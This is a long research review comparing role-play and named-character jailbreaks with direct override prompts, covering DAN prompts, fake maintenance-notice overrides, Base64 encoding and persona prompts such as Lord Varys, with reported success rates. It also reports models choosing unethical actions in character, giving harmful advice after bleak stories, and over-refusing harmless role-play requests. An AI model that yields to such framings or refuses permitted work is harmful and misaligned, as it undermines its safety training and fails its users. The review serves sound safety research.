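# Fictional Characters as Jailbreaks: Why Role-Play Can Outperform Direct Instructions

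## Safety training, role-play and direct override

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to act against its training. Some jailbreaks order the model to drop its rules. Others ask it to play a character, sometimes one from a well-known book or television series, and address the request to that character. In some experiments, role-play changes the model's behavior more than a direct order does, even though the order is more explicit.

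Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, including novels and scripts. They then train it to follow instructions. Safety training then teaches it to decline certain requests, usually by rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI model prefer. The result is an assistant persona, the helpful and harmless character in which the model answers by default. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, uses the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a developer trains a model to avoid, such as helping with a crime or leaking personal information. It defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a restricted request by submitting an altered version of that request.

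A chat model receives its input in labelled parts. The operator of an application writes the system message, which sets the model's task, tone and limits. The user message is what the person types. Many systems also give the model retrieved documents and the output of software tools. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the published rules of several AI companies as a ranking of authority in which the safety rules from training come first, then the system message, then the user message, while documents and tool outputs have no authority. Developers train models to follow this ranking, but the design of a model doesn't guarantee that it will, because any text in the input can influence the output.

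Where a role-play prompt is placed can greatly affect how well it works. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a prompt that tells GPT-4 to play an evil confidant. The model gave on-topic answers to 53 percent of 32 harmful requests when the prompt was a system message, and to none when it was a user message.

Developers could in principle train models to refuse every role, but people use role-play for fiction, games and language practice. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) notes that some models are explicitly trained for it. Harmful role-play prompts also resemble harmless ones. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and found that most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts asking ChatGPT to play a virtual character.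 Training against harmful role-play can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3 had apparently received such training, and it refused even a harmless control question when Wei and colleagues put the question inside their role-play prompts.

### Orders, stories and characters

Suppose a recipe website runs an assistant whose system message limits it to vegetarian dishes, and a user wants a recipe for beef stew. The user could try to get one in any of these ways.

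| Kind of prompt | What it does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Openly tells the model to disregard its rules or ethics | The user tells the model to set the vegetarian rule aside and give the recipe |
| Fictional framing | Presents a request or decision as part of a story or a role | The user asks for a scene in which an innkeeper teaches a guest to make the stew |
| Generic role | Gives the model a fictional role with no known name attached | The user asks the model to answer as a gruff ship's cook |
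| Named character | Gives the model the part of a character who appears in its training text | The user asks the model to answer as Long John Silver, the ship's cook in *Treasure Island* |

Generic roles and named characters are both forms of fictional framing. The ship's cook and Long John Silver have the same job, but Silver's name also brings in what the training text contains about him, including his charm and treachery, without the prompt mentioning any of it. A prompt can assign either role without referring to the vegetarian rule. A user's claim to be a chef is different because it describes the user, and the model still answers as the assistant.

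### Two ways in which safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that a model has to predict text well, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Refusing would then mean disobeying an instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation of the text. In one test, they asked the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, which a refusal rarely follows in ordinary writing. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 6 percent when it was asked to begin with a plain greeting instead.

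They traced this conflict to the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 inherited, rewards the answers that raters prefer but also penalises drift from the pretrained model and includes a term for performance on pretraining text. Some trade-off between safety and pretraining therefore remains however large the model grows.

Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model gains abilities in areas where it has not been trained to refuse. The clearest case was Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand encoded requests and gave on-topic answers to 3 percent of them, whereas GPT-4, the more capable model, could read them and answered 34 percent.

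A direct override fits competing objectives best, since it openly sets instruction following against safety. It probably gains little from mismatched generalisation, because developers can easily anticipate orders to ignore the rules and train against them. Fictional framing may draw on both. An instruction to stay in character competes with safety as any other instruction does, and a polite refusal is an odd way to continue a scene once a villain has started speaking. Safety training may also contain few scenes in which a villain makes the decision. A named character could widen that gap, since pretraining may supply a great deal about the character and safety training very little. On one account, pretraining supplies enough for the name to select a ready-made persona. The closest example in *Jailbroken* is a request for text in the style of a known website, which Wei and colleagues listed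 under mismatched generalisation for much the same reason.

This sorting is partly guesswork because outsiders cannot inspect the safety data of commercial models. The results for Claude v1.3 suggest that it matters which attacks safety training covers. Wei and colleagues report that every role-play attack on it failed, although their results list 9 percent success for one variant. On GPT-4, three of the four role-play prompts they took from a jailbreak-sharing website succeeded on 50 to 75 percent of requests. Encoding requests in Base64 still worked on Claude 38 percent of the time, so training against one kind of prompt had left the model vulnerable to another.

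The two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, remain hypotheses, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm them only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for safeguard failures as insufficiently understood. It tries to refine the account by considering which domains of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two explanations and tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. It also classifies claims of an educational or research purpose under competing objectives, which would mean that a prompt can exploit the conflict without ordering the model to ignore anything.

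### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The early record of role-play jailbreaks is now historical, since it concerns the models of 2023. Shen and colleagues gathered prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023, of which users had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. The earliest and most widespread family descended from a prompt known as DAN, short for "do anything now", which first appeared in their data on January 8, 2023. It instructed ChatGPT to become a character called DAN and repeatedly stated that DAN did not have to follow the rules. A representative version also deducted points for every refusal and included instructions for returning to character after a slip. Prompts in a later family were on average more than twice as long, and added an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions and the claim that a special developer mode was active.

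DAN therefore combined a role with an override and added a penalty scheme. Wei and colleagues interpret it as a case of competing objectives, in which the dense instructions for playing the part exploit instruction following and the required label at the start of each answer exploits pretraining. DAN was also not a named character in the sense used in the table, at least until the prompts had spread across the web. The prompt had to supply the character's traits because no novel or television series had established them.

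These prompts worked well at the time. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them, five from each of the 11 largest families, and measured an average attack success rate of 0.685 on GPT-3.5, with 0.998 for the best prompt. They did not test the role and the override separately, for example with a version of DAN that kept only one of them, so the high success rates cannot be attributed to either. The names Niccolo and Morty appear among the keywords of two other families, so prompt writers may already have been using recognisable names, but the study did not compare these prompts with matched versions that used unnamed roles. A role could even reduce compliance. GPT-3.5 wrote a series of political campaign emails when asked plainly, but refused the same request inside one persona on the grounds that such work was not the persona's purpose.

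The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because companies kept patching their models. On the ChatGPT version of November 6, 2023, about 71 percent of the tested prompts had success rates below 0.1. But the patch seems to have depended heavily on familiar wording, as one would expect from mismatched generalisation. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857.

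### Personas in a current taxonomy

In 2026 Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injection attacks into six classes by how their text is constructed. It puts direct overrides in one class, "instruction manipulation", and personas, simulations, fiction and games in another, "scenario framing". Prompt injection is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. It overlaps with jailbreaking, but a jailbreak targets the model's safety training, while an injection may break only an application's rule, such as a shop's rule about which products to recommend.

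The list of personas covers unrestricted AIs (which now include DAN), special modes, villains, split personalities, sets of traits, and jobs. It has no separate entry for well-known characters. A famous villain and one invented on the spot would get the same label, so data sorted this way cannot be used to tell whether the name made a difference. Personas are also hard to distinguish from direct overrides. A prompt that declares the model's rules void counts as an override, but it counts as a persona if it says the model has entered a mode without rules. Two studies that classify such prompts differently will report different results for how well "role-play" works, even if their models behave identically.

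Damianakis and Psounis link each class of attack to a different weakness. Overrides exploit instruction following and the poor separation between trusted instructions and other text. Scenario framing exploits the fact that training ties safe behaviour to the assistant scenario, which a story replaces. Training a model to prioritise instructions by authority should therefore help against overrides, while defending against scenario framing would require training that keeps behaviour consistent across scenarios. This is a reasoned argument, because the classification is based on the text of attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic.

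Attacks still commonly combine techniques, as DAN did. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 templates from public benchmarks, and the median template combines three techniques from two classes. Only 13.6 percent use scenario framing, and the agent benchmarks on which developers commonly test defences contain no such templates. The collection leaves out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, so these shares are weak evidence of how common fiction is among jailbreaks. However, a good score on a standard injection benchmark may come from a test that includes no fictional characters.

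### Moral choices and harmful content

Researchers who test role-play measure one of two outcomes, and the word "jailbreak" gets applied to both. The first is the quality of a model's moral choices. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, a preprint, used 30 short scenarios with four possible actions each. In one, a seller of medicine must choose between a poor family with a sick child and a wealthy customer who is growing impatient. Every action carries ratings from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, and the average of the five is the agentic ethical score:

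score = (harm + deception + manipulation + selfishness + unfairness) / 5

Lower scores are more ethical. Degradation is the score under attack minus the score without it. Singh tested override, fiction, generic roles and named characters as separate conditions, so their effects can be compared, which the DAN prompts did not allow. The ratings come from a single research group, with no formal check on whether different raters would agree, so differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

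The second outcome is harmful content. Chowdhury and colleagues took harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sorted the responses into refusal, harmful compliance and a remainder that is neither. The remainder can be large. When Wei and colleagues disguised requests to Claude v1.3 with a simple letter-substitution cipher, the model refused 6 percent of them and gave on-topic answers to 3 percent; the other 91 percent of responses were unclear. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 94 percent. Studies also define success differently. Wei and colleagues accepted any on-topic answer without grading its quality, whereas Shen and colleagues required the response to answer the question, so a general description of a botnet with no steps for building one counted as a failure.

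Scores on the two outcomes are not interchangeable, because the tasks differ in kind. In the moral scenarios, the prompt supplies all the options, so the model has nothing to refuse and no dangerous knowledge to reveal. If it picks the ruthless action while playing a ruthless courtier, it may just be playing the part well. Working instructions for a weapon, however, are as usable inside a story as outside one. A model could make cruel choices in character and still withhold such instructions, or the reverse. The prompts also differ, since Singh placed the persona in the system message, the strongest position available, while Chowdhury and colleagues wrapped the role around the request in the user message.

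Two measures of a model's morality can move in opposite directions. Singh used moral-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards moral actions or moral reasoning, on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. Rewarding reasoning slightly improved the model's agentic ethical score without an attack, from 0.048 to 0.032 (lower is better), and the score held up far better under attack. But the model's accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of yes-or-no moral judgements, fell from 78.0 to 66.5 percent. A model's moral judgements can therefore get worse while its choices get better, so neither is a safe guide to how it will respond to a request for malware.

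## Fictional roles and direct overrides compared

Singh tested the same models on the same moral scenarios, giving them either a fictional role or a direct override. Most of the results are for Gemma-2-27B, a 2024 Google model. It is far weaker than current commercial models, so the experiment is more useful for comparing kinds of prompt than for estimating how today's products behave.

### The prompts and the training

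For each attack, Singh added a short text to the start of the system message, then had the model choose one of four actions in a scenario. The fiction prompt casts the model as Lord Varys, the scheming spymaster of *Game of Thrones*. The override imitates a maintenance notice stating that the model's ethical reasoning is off during a test, that an administrator has approved the change, and that every decision must serve strategic self-interest. The other three prompts give arguments against ordinary morality. The pragmatic prompt appeals to practical results, the authority prompt to the findings of an invented economist, and the dilemma prompt to the idea that the choice people call immoral is actually better.

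Singh calls the starting model "Base", although Google had already trained it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. "Untrained" here means only that it had no moral-reward training. Singh then trained copies of it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The opponent copied the model's move from the previous round. One copy earned only the game's payoffs. Another also earned a reward for moral actions, and a third earned the payoffs plus a reward for moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded from 0 to 4. The game had nothing like the sick children or whistleblowers in the scenarios, so any improvement on the scenarios had to carry over from a much simpler setting.

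The first run used 30 scenarios to test the untrained version and three trained versions of each of three models. The second tested only Gemma-2-27B, using 205 scenarios and five random seeds. For the second run, Singh also added an attack prompt before a quarter of the training episodes. These prompts included the override and an unnamed fictional role. Singh kept Varys out of the training to see whether resistance would extend to a character the model had not practised on.

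### The effect on moral choices

In the 30-scenario run, fiction produced the worst score in nine of the 12 combinations of model and training, including all four versions of Gemma-2-27B. The override did more damage than fiction in only two combinations, both on smaller models, and by just 0.001 and 0.009.

A count of wins omits the size of the lead, so the table gives each version's degradation in the 205-scenario run, which is its score under attack minus its score without an attack.

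| Attack | Main content of the prompt | Degradation without moral-reward training | Degradation after reasoning-reward training with personas added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | The part of Lord Varys | 0.220 | 0.122 |
| Override | A false notice that ethical reasoning is off | 0.197 | 0.009 |
| Pragmatic | An argument for results over principles | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| Authority | An invented expert's findings against morality | 0.174 | below 0.010 |
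| Dilemma | An argument that the immoral choice is wiser | 0.094 | 0.007 |

Without moral-reward training, fiction raised the score from 0.060 to 0.280 and the override raised it to 0.257, a difference of 0.023. After reasoning-reward training with personas added, the score without an attack was 0.045. Fiction raised it to 0.167 and the override raised it to 0.054, a difference of 0.113. The gap widened because training removed about 95 percent of the override's effect but only about 45 percent of fiction's.

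An ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma followed a fake maintenance notice almost as readily as it played a ruthless courtier. Fiction worked better than the notice only after the model had been trained to resist the notice. Commercial developers have probably trained their models heavily against overrides, so a similar gap could appear in those models even if fiction isn't especially effective on language models in general.

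Rewarding moral actions instead of moral reasoning produced a weaker version of the same pattern, with degradation of 0.156 under fiction and 0.040 under the override. In Singh's scenario about the sick child's medicine, the reasoning-trained model sold to the poor family at a loss when there was no attack. As Varys, it served the wealthy customer, and so did the untrained model.

The 30-scenario run gives less support to this account. Reasoning-reward training cut fiction's degradation from 0.217 to 0.093 and the override's from 0.153 to 0.021. The training again removed a larger share of the override's effect than of fiction's, but the absolute gap between the attacks barely changed, from 0.064 to 0.072. With the reward for moral actions, the gap shrank slightly, to 0.059.

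Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Singh reports that scores varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 to 0.30. An average over 30 scenarios therefore has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.05, so the initial difference of 0.023 could easily be chance. Over 205 scenarios the standard error falls to between 0.01 and 0.02, so the later difference of 0.113 could not easily be chance. Singh's significance tests compare each attack with no attack, so they do not directly show that fiction is worse than the override.

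On the yes-or-no ETHICS questions, however, fiction was the more damaging attack even before training. Across the five seeds, the untrained model answered 78.0 percent correctly without an attack, 70.7 percent under fiction, and 80.8 percent under the override. This may be because the override demands self-interest, and a question about whether someone else acted wrongly has no self-interested answer, whereas a character who despises morality has a view on almost any moral question.

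### How well the prompts isolate fiction

Singh's fiction prompt combines a role with an amoral creed, an instruction to prefer cunning and survival to conscience, and an order to stay in character at all times. The comparison is therefore between two prompts that both include orders, one presented as a story and the other as a false notice. Measuring how much the story contributes would require one version with the character but no creed, and another with the creed but no character. Singh varied which character the model played but did not separate these parts. Chowdhury and colleagues separated persona, scenario and closing instructions, though they were studying requests for harmful content.

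Singh tested only one wording of the override, a false claim about a software patch that tells the model to ignore ethics. A plain order might work better or worse, so the results may reflect this particular notice as much as overrides in general. The authority prompt also makes the boundary of role-play less clear, because it too assigns a role, that of an economist with an invented name and an impressive career. Singh classifies it as an appeal to credentials, but its form could reasonably make it role-play.

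In the 205-scenario run, the model was trained on the override but not on Varys, so familiarity could also explain part of the gap. Two results suggest that it does not explain all of it. When Singh kept the training prompts but assigned rewards at random, the override still caused degradation of 0.150, so exposure without a moral reward did little. In the 30-scenario run, where training included no attack prompts, the reasoning-trained model still mostly resisted the override.

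All five attacks were in the system message, so Singh treats the results as an upper bound on what such prompts can do. This placement may also affect the ranking, though Singh did not test this. A fake administrator notice is more believable where operators normally write, so moving the attacks to a user message might weaken it more than a role.

The ratings, which Singh did not check for agreement between raters, could also favour one type of prompt. Deception and manipulation make up two of the score's five parts, so a spymaster's cunning may lower the score more than the plain selfishness specified in the override.

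### Stories without instructions

If a story can weaken a model's moral judgement without an accompanying instruction, the role in Singh's fiction prompt may have some effect of its own. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories can do this. They showed ten models a series of bleak stories, then asked them moral questions unrelated to the plot.

The researchers assembled 300 stories. A hundred described homicides and drew on real criminal cases. The other 200 described everyday wrongs, divided equally among mistreatment of vulnerable people, invasions of privacy, violence and deception. Each model answered questions from the Moral Scenarios section of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. The stories contained no instructions on how to answer. Each model answered the same questions with and without the stories, at the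 setting that makes its output most repeatable.

Yu and colleagues report average accuracy losses of 12 to 31 percent. After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60.0 to 49.2 percent and Mistral-7B's from 52.7 to 38.7 percent. Nemotron-49B's barely changed. The everyday stories also lowered several models' accuracy, with violence and invasions of privacy causing the largest average losses. Most of the additional errors were on morally ambiguous questions and questions about vulnerable people. Accuracy fell less on questions about obvious physical harm or dishonesty.

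First-person stories did more damage than third-person versions of the same events, by up to 18 percent in some settings. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model stays consistent with the story's voice and adopts some of its values, which would make the effect similar to role-play. But "I" in a prompt usually refers to the user, so a model could also interpret a first-person account of a killing as the user's confession. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

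Lower accuracy does not always mean laxer morals, which is a larger problem for the comparison with Singh. Yu and colleagues found that some models became too strict and condemned harmless everyday behaviour. They put Mistral-7B in this group, so one of their largest accuracy losses comes from a model that seems to have moved in the opposite direction from Singh's Gemma. The GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 did become more permissive, which is the change that matters for jailbreaks.

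The study also compares bleak stories with no stories, but not with neutral ones. Any long, irrelevant text might distract a model, and neutral stories would have shown how much. However, stories about the mistreatment of vulnerable people lowered accuracy on questions about vulnerable people more than the homicide stories did. This counts against distraction as the whole explanation, because the effect of simple distraction would not be expected to depend on the subject matter.

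There are other reasons to be cautious about the report. It gives accuracy figures without error ranges. It also treats small gains in accuracy as further signs of interference, which makes the hypothesis hard to contradict. Its table of failure patterns includes two Qwen models that are missing from its list of models tested.

Yu and colleagues then looked at advice, which is closer to what people use chatbots for. They gave models the same requests about counselling, education, medicine, and financial and legal matters, with and without a set of bleak stories beforehand. Without the stories, a model asked about divorce recommended a fair division of property under the law. After stories of hidden assets and failed courts, it described ways to move assets out of reach before negotiations began. A model that would otherwise have encouraged a bullied student to talk to someone advised the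 student to stop hoping for help. These selected examples illustrate a risk, but the study does not count how often such changes occurred.

The evidence from these stories suggests that a narrative with no instructions can shift a model's moral answers, sometimes towards permissiveness. Yu and colleagues did not test a direct override, so the evidence cannot show that a narrative is more effective than one.

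### The comparison on harmful content

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) compared role-play with overrides on requests for harmful content. MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The team sent 264 harmful requests, 24 from each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy, to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They then sent versions of the requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Each exchange was one prompt and one response.

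On average, plain requests produced unsafe responses 11.1 percent of the time. Role-play and template attacks raised that rate to 35.7 percent, an increase of roughly 25 percentage points. Direct overrides, encoding tricks and small wording changes raised it to between 12.0 and 14.9 percent, an increase of roughly one to four points.

This gap is much wider than the one Singh found in untrained Gemma, and it comes from eight models that had only their developers' training. It fits the idea that ordinary safety training already covers overrides better than roles, but only weakly supports it because the two studies measure different outcomes. Maple and colleagues count a response as unsafe if it gives actionable help or, in most categories, if it merely treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A villain's approving speech with no useful information could therefore count as unsafe, so the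 35.7 percent is not a rate of harmful compliance.

The benchmark's automated judge adds more uncertainty. When the team checked it against human labels, it missed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. Those error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of all safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 percent even for perfectly safe models, and every attack category averaged less than that. The judge's error rates must therefore vary widely between kinds of response. Maple and colleagues note that narrative responses are among the hard ones to judge. If the judge flags harmless stories more often than plain refusals, it exaggerates role-play's lead.

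The seven categories are also broad, and most contain only one or two of the eleven attacks. The team keeps the attacks' identities secret so that developers cannot train against them. However, it used three models to choose the most successful of several documented versions of each attack. This makes it less likely than in Singh's study that the override performed worse because of an unlucky choice of wording.

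Mixed prompts such as DAN complicate the labels further. MLCommons assigns each attack to one type based on its main mechanism, so an attack counted as one type may also contain the other.

Framings other than fiction also worked. Attacks that wrapped a request in a structured format, without a character or plot, averaged 32.8 percent. Maple and colleagues suggest that prompts succeed when they supply a legitimising frame or a container for the answer, and a story is one way to do that. On this reading, an override does badly because its purpose is obvious and the harmful request is left in plain view.

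### A small test of newer models

Wilson's *The Fictional Framing Problem* makes a similar comparison on newer commercial models. It deserves much less weight than the MLCommons results because it is a personal blog post about a scoring tool that Wilson built himself. He ran 300 evaluations on six models with ten classes of prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, where 1 means that the response fully served the user's real interests without harm, deception or manipulation. Higher scores are better, unlike in Singh's experiment.

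Wilson reports that most of the models resisted explicit DAN-style overrides but did much worse when a similar request came inside a story. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet were the exceptions. On fictional framing, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.92 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B got its lowest single score, 0.00, also on a fictional prompt.

If Wilson divided the evaluations evenly, each of these averages rests on about five responses. His fictional framing category also includes hypothetical questions, claims to be writing a news article, exercises for a security course, and characters without restrictions, who closely resemble DAN. A low score in this category therefore does not necessarily mean that a fictional story got the model to comply.

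A lower score does not necessarily mean that the model gave harmful help. Wilson attributes the result to Opus engaging more fully with the fictional premise and the judge penalising the resulting ambiguity. On a prompt asking about painless suicide methods for a story, Haiku scored 1.00 and Opus 0.63. A response that discussed the story with care but withheld any method might lose points on such a scale, but we can't tell from the score alone whether that happened. Wilson calls his numbers directional signals and warns that they look more authoritative than they are.

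Wilson's follow-up post, *Capability Inversion*, used 58 prompts and about 400 interactions per model. The gap on fictional framing narrowed but remained, with Haiku scoring 0.87 and Opus 0.59. Wilson had since found that the judge sometimes mistook a proper refusal for a failure, and he corrected the scores. The data remain private, so nobody else can check the corrections. The new results also include prompts that rely on a claim of authority, on which Haiku scored 0.88 and Opus 0.65. That gap is nearly as wide as the one for fiction, so whatever lowered Opus's scores was probably not specific to fiction.

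## Named characters and unnamed roles compared

Singh's fiction prompt used one character, Lord Varys, so its effect could have come from that name or from role-play in general. Singh also tried two variants on Gemma-2-27B, one that cast the model as Cersei, the ruthless queen from the same series, and one that gave it a generic role. The results are the main evidence for identity anchoring, the hypothesis that a known name holds a model in a role more firmly than a generic description does.

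### The 30-scenario comparison

The table gives the agentic ethical score for each version of the model, where lower is more ethical. None of these versions was trained on attack prompts.

| Training on the game | No attack | Varys | Cersei | Generic role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.265 | 0.281 | 0.273 |
| Payoffs only | 0.046 | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| Payoffs and a reward for moral actions | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.059 |
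| Payoffs and a reward for moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.045 |

Without moral-reward training, naming the character made no visible difference, because the model already followed an unnamed schemer. The three prompts scored within 0.016 of each other, well inside the noise for 30 scenarios, and after training on payoffs alone, the generic role did the most damage.

Moral-reward training with the reasoning reward removed about 94 percent of the degradation caused by the generic role, but only 57 percent of that caused by Varys and 39 percent of that caused by Cersei. Singh concludes that named characters provide stronger identity anchors.

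Fiction's advantage over the override in this experiment also depends on the two prompts with famous names. In the same run, the reasoning-trained model scored 0.053 under the override, slightly worse than its 0.045 under the generic role. If Singh had chosen the generic role as the standard fiction prompt, the trained model would have seemed to resist fiction and overrides about equally well.

Singh did not report a direct test of the named prompts against the generic one. The closest test compared Varys with no attack and found a difference of 0.093 (p < 0.01, uncorrected for the study's many comparisons). The gap between Varys and the generic role is 0.080, which is probably more than chance if the scores are similarly spread out. The reward for moral actions showed the same pattern, but it came from the same scenarios and prompts, so it is weaker support than a new sample would be.

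### The confound in the larger run

The 205-scenario run seems to confirm the result with much more data.

| Training | No attack | Varys | Cersei | Generic role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.280 | 0.322 | 0.298 |
| Random reward, with attack prompts | 0.062 | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.297 |
| Reward for moral actions, with attack prompts | 0.041 | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.047 |
| Reward for moral reasoning, with attack prompts | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.048 |

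However, this run's training included the generic role but neither Varys nor Cersei. The trained model's near-perfect resistance to the generic role could result from that training, so the gap of 0.10 to 0.12 cannot be attributed to the famous names.

The models trained with moral rewards earned some of them while playing the generic role but never while playing Varys, which confounds the comparison. Attacks appeared in a quarter of the 95 episodes, and the generic role probably appeared in about five, but even those few might have been enough to affect the models' scores. The randomly rewarded model gained nothing from the same prompts, scoring 0.297 under the generic role, almost exactly the untrained score. That doesn't remove the confound, because its rewards didn't depend on moral behavior.

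The 30-scenario run doesn't have this problem, so the case for identity anchoring rests mainly on the smaller experiment.

Singh reports that resistance carried over to the held-out characters, since Cersei's score fell from 0.322 to 0.151. But in the 30-scenario run, reasoning-reward training with no attack prompts had already reduced her score from 0.281 to 0.175. The attack prompts may have contributed nothing to her decline in the larger run. The two runs used different sets of scenarios, so subtracting one result from the other cannot show whether they helped.

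In the larger run, having a famous name also looks less like a single cause. In the untrained model, Cersei and Varys differ by 0.042, and the generic role falls between them. In the reasoning-trained models, Cersei did more damage than Varys over 30 scenarios but less over 205 scenarios.

### Other differences between the prompts

Singh tested only two famous characters, Varys and Cersei, both schemers from *Game of Thrones*, and used one wording for each. The results may not hold for a comic-book villain, a detective or a historical figure.

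Singh prints the Varys prompt but not the other two, so readers cannot compare their length or forcefulness. The Varys prompt has about 80 words and includes an order to stay in character. A generic prompt without that order might be easier to resist for reasons unrelated to fame. In the untrained model, the generic prompt did about as much damage as Varys, so it was not simply a weaker prompt. It could still have been easier to train against, for example if its contempt for morality was more explicit and made it resemble the override.

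Small differences between role prompts can have large effects. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares 15 user-shared role prompts. The baseline attack success rate was 14 percent; some prompts lowered it by up to 10 percentage points, and others raised it by up to 50. A persona's effect also depended on the attack used with it. Giving Llama-2-7B a conscientious personality added 56 points to the success rate of one jailbreak method, 4 points to another and nothing to a third. These figures measure harmful content rather than moral choices, but they suggest that testing one wording per character is not enough.

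The creed in the Varys prompt also makes him more amoral than he is in the series, where he claims to serve the realm. Some of the damage may come from that description instead of from what the model learned about him.

Another of Singh's attacks, the authority prompt, features an invented economist. It raised the untrained model's score to 0.229, but the reasoning-trained model scored only 0.040 in the 30-scenario run, close to its score without an attack. This suggests that a name and a biography are not enough to keep an attack effective after this training. It is weak evidence about fame, though, because the economist argues from research findings and the prompt doesn't present her as a character in a story.

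### The missing experiment

A better test would keep the text of the prompt constant and change only the name. One version would use a famous name, another an invented name and a third no name at all. The researchers would need several characters and several wordings, and would have to keep all of them out of the training. For a villain, the possible explanations predict different results in a model with moral-reward training:

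| Source of the effect | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the character | The famous name does more damage than the invented name, which does about as much as no name |
| Having any name | The famous and invented names do similar damage, and both do more than no name |
| The description and the orders | All three versions do similar damage |

The invented name is an important control because even an irrelevant name can affect a model. *Principled Personas* (2025), which tested whether expert personas help models with ordinary tasks, found that details such as names and colours often made performance worse, even in the largest models.

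The experiment should also include virtuous characters, again with each kind of name. If a famous name works by making the model adopt the character's values, a famous hero should leave the model's choices unchanged or improve them. If any strong role weakens the effect of safety training, heroes should make the choices worse too. Singh tested no heroes, so the existing results fit both explanations.

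Two studies of role-play quality partly resemble this design. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 211 characters in the same format. Of these characters, 109 came from well-known films, dramas and animations, and 102 were newly invented. Five open models played the characters in interviews and longer scenes, and GPT-4o judged the performances.

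Whether a character was well known or invented had little effect on how well the models played it. In the interviews, average scores for the two groups differed by at most 0.07, with all averages between 4.4 and 4.7. In the longer scenes, invented characters tended to score slightly higher, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five models. Swapping the personal details of a known and an invented character while keeping the rest of each profile barely changed the scores. A character's morality had a much larger effect. All five models played immoral characters worse than moral ones, and rewriting only a character's motivations produced about half the effect of rewriting nearly the whole profile.

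This seems to count against identity anchoring, but Jun and colleagues limit the finding to rich profiles. Their profiles averaged about 600 words, which left little for a name to add. A name may matter more in an 80-word prompt like Singh's. Jun and colleagues also measured how convincingly a model played its part, and a model could play Varys unconvincingly and still choose the ruthless option.

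Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, changed the name more directly by replacing it with an anonymous label in existing character profiles. On a Chinese benchmark of 77 characters, scored from 1 to 5, average consistency with the character fell from 3.25 to 3.23 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 2.88 to 2.79 for GPT-4o, but didn't fall for Llama 3.1 405B. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant, and it was largest in the score for the character's behaviour, which fell from 2.84 to 2.61.

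The anonymous profiles still contained clues. Harry Potter's, for example, mentioned his friends Ron and Hermione, so a model could easily have worked out whom it was playing. The small losses may therefore understate how much the models relied on recognising the character. Peng and Chen also did not measure safety, and they tested missing names rather than invented ones.

### Names and toxic language

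*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, compared the effects of names and plain descriptions on toxic output. It assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo through the system message. Most were historical or public figures, and nine were descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". The instruction was to copy the persona's style and included no biography, so only the name or description changed.

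The researchers then mostly asked for negative remarks about countries, religions, professions and other groups. An automated tool rated the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1, and they used the highest rating from five attempts.

| Persona | Average toxicity | Share of requests for toxic remarks that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| Named businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
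| Named dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
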